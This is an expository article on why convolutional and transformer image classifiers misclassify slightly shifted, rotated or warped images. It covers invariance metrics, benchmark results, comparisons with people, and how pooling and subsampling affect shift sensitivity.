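# Why image classifiers fail on slightly distorted inputs, and how far pooling, robust features and distorted training data help

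## Distortion, invariance and how they are measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of brightness values, and returns a label such as "golf ball" or "Tibetan terrier". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on labelled pictures. A network can score very well on a standard test and still return a different label when the picture moves by a single pixel. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss shrank a photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, pasted it at a random place in a black frame of 224 by 224 pixels, and recorded the network's label. Then they moved the photograph by one pixel and recorded the label again. People cannot tell the two pictures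 apart, but for some networks the label changed in close to three cases out of ten.

Newer and much larger models have the same weakness. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether an image contained two monarch butterflies. The model's answer changed from yes to no when they shifted the image two pixels sideways.

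### Displacement fields

A distortion moves the contents of an image without changing its correct label. Noise and lighting changes are a separate problem because they alter brightness values but not positions. A distortion is usually described by a displacement field, which gives the horizontal shift Δx and vertical shift Δy of each pixel (x, y). Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, used such fields to generate extra training images of handwritten digits. If Δx = 1 and Δy = 0 everywhere, the whole image moves one pixel to the right. If Δx = αx and Δy = αy, with x and y measured from the centre, the image grows by a factor of 1 + α.

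Shifts, rotations, stretches and shears all fit one formula, the affine map. A point v = (x, y) goes to

v′ = Mv + b

where M is a 2-by-2 matrix and b is a fixed shift. The displacement is then v′ − v = (M − I)v + b, with I the matrix that changes nothing.

| Distortion | Δx | Δy |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by (p, q) | p | q |
| Rotation by θ | x(cos θ − 1) − y sin θ | x sin θ + y(cos θ − 1) |
| Horizontal stretch by s | (s − 1)x | 0 |
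| Shear by k | ky | 0 |
| Elastic warp | smooth random values | smooth random values |

A rotation by an angle θ moves a pixel at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2). In a 224-pixel picture, the middle of each edge is 112 pixels from the centre, so a 5-degree rotation moves it by 2 × 112 × sin 2.5°, or about 10 pixels. The corners move by about 14 pixels, and the centre stays put. Even this slight rotation therefore moves the outer parts of the picture about ten times as far as the one-pixel shift above.

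Simard and colleagues made elastic warps, which can't be described by a matrix, by drawing a random horizontal and vertical displacement between −1 and 1 for every pixel, smoothing the resulting field with a Gaussian blur, and multiplying it by a strength factor. The effect depends on the width of the blur. With almost no blur, neighbouring pixels move in unrelated directions and the picture breaks up. With a very wide blur, all the pixels move together and the picture just shifts. At intermediate widths, the strokes wobble much as they do when a hand is unsteady.

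Displaced pixels rarely land exactly on the grid, so the program works backwards. For each pixel of the new picture, it follows the displacement field to a point in the old one and blends the four nearest values. The picture therefore moves opposite to the field, so fetching each value from one pixel to the right moves the picture left. In Simard and colleagues' example, the point lies three quarters of the way from one column to the next and halfway between two rows. The upper grey values, 3 and 7, blend to 6, and the lower ones, 5 and 9, blend to 8. The new pixel gets 7, halfway between those two results.

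### Why comparing pixels fails

The obvious way to recognise a picture is to compare it pixel by pixel with stored examples and choose the closest. Closeness is usually measured by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel.

A black-and-white image shows a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels long. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels from black to white and 20 others from white to black, so the shifted image is at a Euclidean distance of √40, about 6.3, from the original. Shifting it by ten pixels gives the same distance. Erasing 5 of the stroke's pixels instead gives a distance of only √5, about 2.2, and erasing the whole stroke gives √20, about 4.5. A blank image is therefore closer to the original than an image of the same stroke shifted by one pixel.

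Simard, LeCun and Denker (1992), in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, called pixel distances "not particularly meaningful" for patterns, and proposed a distance that first allows each image to move a little along its possible distortions. The problem also affects safety testing, because research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model, has mostly defined "slightly" by pixel distance. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, objected that a small rotation looks harmless to a person but is a large change by that measure. They found that protecting a model against small pixel changes does not protect it against rotations and shifts.

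### A convolutional network from input to label

A convolutional network detects small patterns throughout the image, then patterns formed by those patterns, rather than comparing whole images. Simard and colleagues' digit classifier is small enough to follow from input to output.

The input is a grid of 29 by 29 brightness values. The first layer has five filters, each a 5-by-5 block of weights. The network places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each brightness value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products and a constant. A large sum means the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter uses the same 25 weights at every position, and the resulting grid of sums is its feature map. After training, the five filters looked like detectors of edges, ink and crossings.

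A nonlinearity then acts on each sum separately. The best-known one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of filters would be equivalent to one larger filter.

The network then subsamples by keeping only every second filter position. A 5-by-5 filter fits at 25 positions along a 29-pixel row, so this leaves maps of 13 by 13. The second layer applies 50 filters, each to all five maps together, and subsamples again to produce 50 maps of 5 by 5. Each number in these maps depends on a patch 13 pixels wide in the original image, which is large enough to hold a good part of a digit.

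The last part, the classifier, passes all 1,250 numbers (50 maps of 25 positions) through a layer of 100 units and then to ten outputs, one per digit. The digit with the largest output is the answer. These layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit has a separate weight for every incoming number.

Larger networks use the same design with more layers and larger images. Many add pooling, which replaces a neighbourhood of responses with its maximum or average. Many also end with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean before the final classification.

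### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, T for a distortion and f for a network or some part of one. Then f is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x)

and equivariant if

f(Tx) = T f(x).

The final label should be invariant, but the feature maps that lead to it should be equivariant. If a dog moves ten pixels to the right, the peak in the map that marks snouts should move by the same amount. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, except at the image border, because it uses the same weights at every position. It is not equivariant to rotations. A filter for vertical edges responds weakly to the same edge turned horizontal, and rotating the feature map does not restore the response.

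Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, show in one line why equivariant layers are worth having. If f is equivariant and the classifier g that follows it is invariant, then

g(f(Tx)) = g(T f(x)) = g(f(x)),

so the network as a whole is invariant. Global averaging is such a g for shifts, since moving the values around a map does not change their mean. Azulay and Weiss point out what follows: a network that keeps every position in every layer and averages at the end gives the same output for any shift of any pattern, including patterns unlike anything in its training data.

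Practical networks do not keep every position, because doing so takes too much memory and computation. After subsampling by two, an input shift of two pixels should become a shift of one, but an input shift of one pixel should become a shift of half a pixel, and the grid has no such position. The proof therefore does not apply to most real networks.

Azulay and Weiss also distinguish full invariance, which holds for any input pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns that resemble the training pictures. A network can learn partial invariance from examples, and tests on pictures similar to the training ones will not reveal that it lacks full invariance.

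Fully connected layers also make a classifier sensitive to position. Suppose that one of the 50 maps in the digit reader responds to the corner at the top of a 7. Each unit in the next layer has 25 weights for that map, one per position, and training adjusts each separately. If the corner always fell in the second row and second column during training, only the weight for that position was trained on it. If the 7 then moves far enough, the same response is multiplied by a different weight, which may have any value. Simard and colleagues give the extreme case of a network made only of fully connected layers. Its results would be identical if it were retrained with the pixels of every image scrambled in the same fixed way, because nothing in the network represents which pixels are neighbours. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications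 for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, regard the final fully connected layers as the main bottleneck in older designs and replace them with global averaging. They still find a smaller sensitivity to shifts, which they trace to subsampling.

### Consistency and worst-case accuracy

There are two common ways to score a classifier under distortion, and they can give very different impressions of the same model.

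Consistency is the share of images whose predicted label survives a randomly chosen distortion. With 1{…} standing for 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false,

consistency = average over images x and random T of 1{f(Tx) = f(x)}.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every distortion in an allowed set. With y for the true label,

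worst-case accuracy = average over images x of the minimum over T of 1{f(Tx) = y}.

Suppose a model labels 100 test images correctly, and each image has ten allowed shifts. For 60 images, the model also labels all ten shifted versions correctly. For each of the other 40, exactly one shift changes the label. Only 40 of the 1,000 shifted images get a different label, so consistency is 96%, but worst-case accuracy is 60% because the model labels only 60 images correctly under every shift. The gap is wider for a classifier that labels every image "dog". Its consistency is 100%, but if one image in ten shows a dog, its worst-case accuracy is 10%.

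Real models show the same split. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested XCiT-Small, a vision transformer (a network that cuts the picture into patches and mixes information between them). Its ordinary accuracy was 82.0% and its consistency 91.4%, but its worst-case accuracy was 70.9% over the 169 positions produced by shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. If the label flips had fallen at random across images, almost no image would have been classified correctly at all 169 positions, so the flips must be concentrated in a minority of images whose labels change under many shifts.

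Consistency is the more useful measure when distortions happen by chance, as when a camera wobbles, and worst-case accuracy is more useful when someone can choose the distortion. Michaeli and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps moving in front of a face scanner until it accepts them.

To search for the worst-case change to individual pixels, researchers normally follow the slope of the model's error uphill. Engstrom and colleagues found this unreliable for rotations and shifts because the error has many peaks. Instead, they tested every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 per image. This is feasible only because three numbers describe the whole distortion. A finer grid might still find a failure that a coarser one missed, so published worst-case accuracy figures are upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy.

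Definitions also vary between papers. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, measures consistency by comparing predictions for two randomly shifted copies of an image. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, report a worst-case score that compares each prediction with the model's original prediction, not the correct label, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer scores well. Any score based on labels can also mislead, because a changed label may reflect a near tie between two classes. Azulay and Weiss therefore also measured how much the probability of the top class changed.

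### Cyclic and realistic shifts

Shifting an image to the right leaves a gap on the left. A cyclic shift fills it with the pixels pushed off the right edge. For an image of width W shifted by Δ pixels, the new value in column w is the old value in column (w − Δ) mod W. Zhang used cyclic shifts on small images because no pixels are lost. The filters wrapped around the edges too, so any change in the output had to come from the network. However, cameras don't produce cyclic shifts, and the wrap-around can leave a visible seam.

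In a realistic shift, such as when a camera turns slightly, new scene content enters the picture. Shifman and Weiss imitate this by resizing a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cutting out a 224 by 224 window, and moving the window. Moving it one pixel sideways removes one column of pixels and adds another, each less than half a percent of the picture. Even a change this small can break invariance in a network without subsampling, because each layer amplifies the small differences at the border and spreads them inward, as Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) explain in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. A model can therefore score 100% on cyclic shifts and still fail on realistic ones, as Shifman and Weiss found with a model that has a proven guarantee for cyclic shifts.

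Real camera movement also rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli and colleagues treat the image as samples of a continuous picture, which they can shift by any fraction of a pixel and sample again. A classifier that is invariant to whole-pixel shifts may not be invariant to fractional ones.

### Where invariance should stop

A classifier that is invariant to every rotation cannot read numbers, because a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, and f(Tx) = f(x) would force the same label on both. The test in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) depends on this fact, since a model has to predict which string a picture of text would show after a 180-degree rotation. For Rosenfeld and colleagues, whether a rotation should matter depends on the question. It should not affect the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?", but it can properly change the answer to "Is the squirrel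 climbing up?"

An object's position in a photograph can also help a classifier identify it. Azulay and Weiss found that nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, appear in centred close-ups. They warn that guaranteed invariance for every possible pattern may lower accuracy on such data, because the classifier could no longer use position to identify the object.

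Elastic warps most need a limit, because a strong enough warp will turn a 1 into a 7. Any test of invariance therefore has to fix the range of distortions in advance. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image size. They chose these limits so that the images would still look much the same to a person.

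## How far accuracy falls on shifted and rotated images

An ordinary classifier can lose less than one percent of its accuracy or nearly all of it when images are slightly rotated or shifted. The loss depends on the images and, even more, on whether the distortion is random or chosen to do the most harm.

Engstrom and colleagues measured both cases on three standard collections. MNIST has handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 has photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which the network received at 299 by 299 pixels. They used a small convolutional network for the digits and ResNets for the photographs. ResNets are a common family of convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers. None of the networks had trained on rotated images, but the two photograph classifiers had trained on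 randomly placed crops, as is usual.

Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted them by up to 3 pixels for the small images or 24 for ImageNet. For the average case, they drew distortions at random from this range. For the worst case, they tried all 775 combinations of rotation and shift on a grid, with angles 2 degrees apart and ImageNet shifts 12 pixels apart.

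| Accuracy (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Random shift | 98.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 |
| Random rotation | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Random shift and rotation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst shift | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Worst rotation | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
| Worst shift and rotation | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The ImageNet network lost about one in six of its correct answers when images were distorted at random, and more than half under the worst distortion for each image. On CIFAR-10, the network classified hardly any images correctly under every combination of shift and rotation tested. The gap between random and worst-case accuracy was widest for the digit classifier, which correctly read 94.2% of digits after a random distortion but only 26.0% under every distortion tested.

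The averages look mild because most images fail under only a few of the 775 distortions. But about a tenth of the digits that the network classified correctly at first failed under at least 155 distortions, a fifth of the grid.

Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting on all three collections, but the range of rotations was also more severe. A 30-degree rotation moves the middle of each edge of a 299-pixel picture by about 77 pixels, while the largest shift was 24 pixels in each direction. Combining the two lowered accuracy further. At least a third of the digits were classified correctly under every shift alone and every rotation alone, but misclassified under some combination of the two.

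These networks are old. The newer transformer XCiT-Small lost only about 11 points in its worst-case test, but that test used no rotations and shifts of at most six pixels.

### Lost edges and black borders

Shifting or rotating an image moves part of it out of the frame, and in this test black pixels filled the gap. A shift of 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically removes 18% of a CIFAR-10 image. The networks may have failed only because part of the object was missing.

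To test whether missing content caused the drop in accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. The ImageNet network's accuracy was 73.6% without distortion, 46.6% under random distortions and 15.4% in the worst case. The worst-case accuracy was lower than the 31.4% in the original test, so missing content cannot be the main cause on ImageNet.

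The objection is stronger for CIFAR-10. Adding the border raised worst-case accuracy under shifts alone from 66.2% to 83.4%, which suggests that cropping caused much of the damage. Cropping does not explain the damage from rotations, because worst-case accuracy under rotations alone was only 12.4% even with the border.

Accuracy also depends on what fills the gap. Engstrom and colleagues tried a mirror image of the picture's edge, and found that networks trained with one kind of filling did much worse when tested with the other. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues avoided black pixels by surrounding each picture with copies of itself before moving it, so in a shifted picture the pixels that left one side reappeared on the opposite side (a cyclic shift). A VGG-16, an older convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers, still had an average relative loss of 9% over shifts of up to 50 pixels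 in each direction.

### Why gradient search misses most failures

A gradient search starts from a random horizontal shift, vertical shift and angle. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each would affect the network's error, then moves all three in the direction that raises the error fastest. Engstrom and colleagues ran it for 200 steps and compared it with the full grid and with a crude alternative, trying ten random distortions and keeping the worst.

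| Accuracy (%) after each search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random distortions | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Full grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On both photograph collections, the gradient search did about as much harm as a single random distortion. Ten blind guesses did far more.

The error has many peaks, so a search that only climbs will stop at the nearest one, however low it is. The harmful angles for one photograph are also scattered, so the network may get the picture wrong at one angle, right at a slightly larger one, and wrong again further on. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, with no slope for the search to follow.

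Gradient search works much better when an attacker changes individual pixels, because the peaks in the loss then tend to be about equally high and almost any of them is good enough for the attack. Since the search is weaker on rotations, a model that withstands it there may be no more robust than the networks in the table. The ten guesses also matter for security, because an attacker can make them without knowing the network's weights, just by submitting pictures and reading the answers.

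### One-pixel changes

Azulay and Weiss did not search for harmful distortions. They applied a fixed one-pixel change to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the label changed, so their results describe average harm. They tested six networks, including two separately trained copies each of VGG16 and ResNet50, and made the change in four ways:

- **Crop.** Cut a random square out of the photograph, resize it to 224 by 224 pixels, then move the square by one pixel diagonally.
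- **Black frame.** Move a shrunken photograph by one pixel inside a black frame, as described earlier.
- **Filled frame.** Do the same, but replace the black with a blend of nearby picture colours.
- **Resizing.** Leave the small photograph where it is in the black frame and enlarge it from 100 to 101 pixels.

In some of these tests, the label changed for close to 30% of photographs. With crops, it changed for only about 5% to 14%. The two copies of ResNet50 changed their labels for 6% and 14% of photographs with crops, and for 20% and 29% in the black frame, so the details of training matter as well as the design of the network.

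Near ties between classes don't explain these changes. In the black frame, the probability ResNet50 gave to its top class moved by about nine percentage points on average, even counting the photographs whose label stayed the same.

Crops give lower rates because they resemble the training pictures, which were cropped the same way. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the photograph inside the frame, the more modern networks changed their label about 10% of the time near 220 pixels and about 30% near 100 pixels.

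The same pattern appeared in the crop test. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each image was by its similarity to its ten closest training images, using features from one of ResNet50's last layers. The label almost never changed for the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones, such as a dog photographed at a distance among other objects. The crop rate of 5% to 14% is therefore an average over images whose labels change at very different rates.

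The networks never trained on small photographs surrounded by black, so one can object that the framed pictures are unfair. Azulay and Weiss reply that people recognise the objects just as well in the frame, and that a fully invariant network would pass the test whatever it had trained on. Both tests are useful because they cover different cases. The crop test estimates how often a network will fail on well-framed photographs like those in its training set, but it underestimates failures on the small, off-centre objects that a robot's camera will often capture.

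### Stretching, shear and elastic warps

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) turned test photographs into short videos of more than 30 frames. In one video the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and in others it slowly rotates, changes size, or tilts as if the viewpoint were moving. They counted how often the classifier's label changed from one frame to the next. The table compares AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012, with the later ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 figures are calculated from the paper's reported ratios to AlexNet.

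| Label changes per frame (%) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| Rotation | 13.1 | 6.8 |
| Tilt | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Change of size | 23.5 | 11.3 |
| Shear | 10.7 | not reported |

The result for shifts is close to the lower end of Azulay and Weiss's crop rates, as expected for photographs with ordinary framing. A rate of 4.8% means about one and a half label changes per 30-frame film. The rows do not show which distortion is worst, because a one-pixel shift and a small rotation have no common unit.

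Elastic warps are part of ImageNet-C, a companion test in which Hendrycks and Dietterich degrade photographs in 15 ways at five strengths each. Averaged over the five strengths, elastic warping lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to about 35% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 45%. ResNet-50, the newer network, was still more accurate on warped pictures, but it lost about 31 points, compared with 21 for AlexNet. That is an increase of nearly half, the largest proportional increase for any of the 15 degradations. The test did not search for the most harmful warp of each picture.

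More accurate networks do cope better with shrinking. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, reduced the size of ImageNet pictures step by step for 20 networks from seven families. For each network, Kirupakaran recorded the smallest relative size S at which it kept a set fraction of its full-size accuracy A. The best straight line through the results was

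S = 1.639 − 1.282A.

A network with 70% accuracy therefore needs pictures at about 74% of full size, and one with 80% accuracy needs only about 61%. The line accounts for 79% of the variation between networks, and adding the number of weights explains almost no more. Networks whose internal features changed little as the picture shrank tolerated the shrinking no better than the others.

Shrinking also destroys fine detail, so part of this loss comes from missing information rather than a lack of invariance. By the definition of S, a positive deviation from the line means that a network needed larger pictures than predicted, but Kirupakaran treats it as a sign of extra tolerance when listing the networks that beat the line.

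### The smallest distortion that changes the label

All the tests so far fix a range of distortions and count failures. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the smallest distortion that changes a classifier's answer, which is another way to measure the worst case. This requires a single scale for shifts, rotations and changes of size. Pixel distance is unsuitable because it scores a ten-pixel shift of the 20-pixel stroke described earlier no higher than a one-pixel shift.

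They solved this by measuring the length of the path the picture takes as it moves gradually from its original to its distorted form, adding up the small pixel differences along the way. For the thin stroke, each pixel of movement adds √40, so a ten-pixel shift counts ten times as much as a one-pixel shift. If several routes lead to the same distorted picture, the shortest one counts. Dividing this length by the Euclidean length of the original image, which is the square root of its summed squared brightness values, makes different images comparable. The search spreads outwards over a grid of distortions in order of path length and stops at the first distortion that changes the label.

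On MNIST, a two-layer convolutional network with a test error of 0.7% had average robustness scores of 1.7 for shifts, 1.9 for rotations combined with changes of size, and 1.5 for all three together, where higher scores mean more robustness. Moving a three-pixel-wide vertical stroke by one pixel adds about 0.8 to the score, so a score of 1.7 corresponds to a shift of about two pixels.

Robustness scores on CIFAR-10 were much lower. For a three-layer network, a picture with an average score or less looked almost the same as the distorted version that changed its label. Adding the third layer lowered the test error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the robustness score a lot. The close link Kirupakaran found between accuracy and tolerance, which concerns average accuracy on shrunken pictures, therefore does not hold for every distortion or for the worst case.

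Manitest becomes slow as the number of adjustable quantities grows. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaced the grid with a gradient search called ManiFool, which allowed tests of ImageNet networks on affine maps, including shear and unequal stretching. In one example, an imperceptible affine distortion changed AlexNet's label for a horse to a breed of dog.

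Gradient search did badly for Engstrom and colleagues, so ManiFool's results need checking. On 1,000 MNIST digits, ManiFool came close to Manitest, with an average score for shifts of 1.68 against Manitest's 1.54. For shifts, rotations and changes of size together, the scores were 1.26 and 1.25, and ManiFool took about a tenth of the time. Nobody made the same comparison on ImageNet, and Engstrom and colleagues doubt that ManiFool gets as close to the true minimum there. If it misses smaller distortions that fool the networks, its scores make the networks look more robust than they are.

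Kanbak and colleagues also measured average harm by finding the path length at which random distortions change half of all labels. Within each family of networks, deeper ones did better on both measures. Depth was not the only factor, since ResNet-18 was less robust than the shallower VGG-16. The networks also ranked somewhat differently on the two measures, so a network's robustness to random distortions only roughly predicts its robustness to the worst ones.

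### Several distortions at once

Abbas and Deny, in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, tested 38 networks on computer-generated pictures of 17 objects. Rotating the objects from upright lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points on average, and by 14.5 points for the best network, which had trained on 300 million images. Many of these rotations show a different side of the object, which no displacement field can do. For most networks, though, rotations within the plane of the picture lowered accuracy almost as much.

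When Abbas and Deny rotated the objects about all three axes and also changed their size, the loss in accuracy grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, the chance of a correct answer under both changes roughly equaled the chance under rotation multiplied by the chance under resizing.

The rule also roughly fits Engstrom and colleagues' averages for ImageNet. The network kept 96.4% of its original accuracy under random shifts and 89.4% under random rotations. Multiplying the original accuracy by both percentages predicts 65.5% accuracy for shifts and rotations together, and the measured figure was 63.4%. The rule fails for worst-case accuracy on digits, where it predicts about 64% and the measured figure was 26.0%. Someone who chooses the distortion can look for a shift and a rotation that do harm only in combination.

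### How people compare

People also make more mistakes on distorted pictures, so a fair comparison has to give people and networks the same task. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers in a laboratory each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. The volunteers chose among 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. The researchers added up each network's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes within a category, so neither the volunteers nor the networks had to distinguish between dog breeds.

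The volunteers were clearly more robust than VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 to rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They also did better on eidolons, which are pictures that a program distorts by displacing small parts. An earlier report of this work, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), gives figures for eidolons in which coarse and fine detail move together, which makes them similar to elastic warps. At a medium strength, people were right 75.3% of the time and the networks 38.3%. Both did well at very low strengths and fell to chance at very high ones.

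Other experiments found smaller gaps. The networks in *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) had extra training for the task, and on the mildest shape distortion GoogLeNet's median accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 81.0% for people. *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models* (2022) reports that random rotation lowered a VGG network's accuracy at detecting animals from 99% to 85%, about the human level. That task is much easier, because a network that mistakes a rotated dog for a bear still gets the right answer.

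The same kinds of change are also difficult for both people and networks. In *Humans and deep networks largely agree ...*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) tested 89 people and two convolutional networks on computer-generated images of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals. For both, changes of position were easiest, followed by rotation in the plane of the picture and then changes of size. Rotation in depth, which turns another side of the object towards the viewer, was hardest.

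All these human results are averages. None of the experiments tested one person on hundreds of distortions of the same picture to find one that fails, so there is no human figure to compare with the worst-case accuracy of 31.4% on ImageNet. Experiments that flash a picture for a fraction of a second may also underestimate how well people can recognise a rotated object when they have time to look. Abbas and Deny point to older experiments in which people took longer to recognise an object the further it was turned from upright, whereas a standard network uses the same amount of computation on every picture.

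## What pooling layers absorb and what they miss

Designers added pooling to convolutional networks so that small shifts and warps would not change the answer. Pooling does absorb some movement, but Azulay and Weiss changed the labels produced by networks with pooling layers by shifting the input one pixel. On some patterns, pooling makes the output more sensitive to a shift.

### From the cat's visual cortex to averaging layers

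The idea comes from neuroscience. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from 303 single brain cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. They classed 233 as simple cells. A simple cell had regions where light raised its firing next to regions where light lowered it, so it responded well only to a slit or edge at one angle and in one place. Turning the slit by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually made the response much weaker.

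The other 70 cells, the complex ones, also needed the right angle, but position mattered much less. One responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in an area 3 degrees across. This cell fired when the slit appeared in the lower half of the area or disappeared from the upper half, so position still mattered a little.

Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle but cover slightly different places. Wherever an edge falls, it excites at least one of the simple cells, which tends to excite the complex cell. They called the scheme tentative because they had no way to trace the connections.

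Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built this wiring into an artificial network. Its S-cells detect a pattern at one place, and each C-cell collects the outputs of a small neighbourhood of S-cells that all detect the same pattern. When the pattern moves slightly, a different S-cell responds and the C-cell stays active. The C-cell adds up its inputs, giving the nearer ones more weight, rather than taking their maximum. It then passes the total x through x/(α + x), which levels off as x grows. With α = 1, a total of 9 gives 0.90 and a total of 18 gives 0.95, so one strong input has nearly the same effect as two.

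The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells, with fewer and more widely spaced cells at each stage, until one C-cell per pattern covers the whole input. Fukushima wrote that position did not affect the response of these last cells "at all". But the wider spacing is a form of subsampling, so the neocognitron had the weakness that later networks inherited.

Around 1990, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues claimed more modestly, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, that averaging gives "a certain level of invariance". Their network read postcodes on American mail. Each layer of filters fed a layer that averaged 2 by 2 blocks of responses, which cut the feature maps from 24 by 24 to 12 by 12, and later from 8 by 8 to 4 by 4. Le Cun and colleagues argued that a network needs to know only roughly where a complex feature is, and that recording its position less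 precisely helps because a slight distortion then changes the record less. The network misread 3.4% of the test digits.

### Movement inside a window

Max pooling divides a feature map into windows and keeps the largest response in each. Take a row of four positions with windows of two, and a single response of 9:

- At position 1, the row is [9, 0, 0, 0] and pooling gives [9, 0].
- At position 2, the row is [0, 9, 0, 0] and pooling still gives [9, 0].
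- At position 3, the row is [0, 0, 9, 0] and pooling gives [0, 9].

When a response moves by one pixel, the pooled output stays the same if the response remains inside its window and changes if it crosses into the next one. If the response starts at a random place, windows of width k absorb a one-pixel step with probability (k − 1)/k, which is one half for a width of two. A diagonal step has to stay inside the window in both directions, so 2-by-2 windows absorb only one in four diagonal steps. Wider windows absorb more movement but record position more coarsely.

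Average pooling absorbs the same steps in this example, but outputs 4.5 instead of 9. The two methods differ when a window holds several responses. For the pair [9, 1], the maximum is 9 and the average is 5, while for [5, 5] both are 5. Averaging can therefore give the same output for one strong response as for two moderate ones, while max pooling discards every response but the strongest. Early networks mostly used average pooling, but according to Zhang, designers switched to max pooling because it gave higher accuracy in experiments.

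Global pooling uses a single window that covers the whole map, so a response stays inside the window as long as it stays in the picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows the benefit with 16 by 16 pixel images of either a plus sign or a circle. With global max pooling, a network trained only on shapes near the centre lost no accuracy on shapes near the corners.

Taking a global maximum or average preserves information about how strongly a pattern appears but discards where it appears. If the arrangement of parts matters, earlier layers have to detect it as a pattern of its own. Global averaging also dilutes small objects, because a response at one position in a 7-by-7 map contributes only a forty-ninth of its value to the mean. A global maximum avoids this dilution but depends on a single position.

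### A one-step shift that doubles the output

Zhang gives a short example in which max pooling fails. Pooling the signal [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1] in pairs gives [0, 1, 0, 1]. A cyclic shift of one step to the left turns the signal into [0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0]. Every pair now contains a 1, so pooling gives [1, 1, 1, 1]. The alternating pattern has disappeared and the mean output has doubled.

Max pooling combines two operations. The first, a dense maximum, takes the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour. For the original signal this gives [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1]. The second, subsampling, keeps every second value. Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh gives [0, 1, 0, 1], and keeping the others gives [1, 1, 1, 1]. These are the two outputs above. Shifting the signal by one step only changes which half of the dense maxima the network keeps.

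The dense maximum is equivariant to shifts. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) proves the same for every kind of pooling without subsampling. After a shift, the window around the new position holds the same values as the window around the old position did, so any rule for reducing them to one number gives the same result. Subsampling is the only step in a pooling layer that breaks equivariance.

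The choice of pooling still affects how much damage the subsampling does, as the same signal shows:

| Operation | Original signal | Shifted signal | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of each pair | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, then 1 |
| Average of each pair | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 both times |
| Every second value, no pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 both times |
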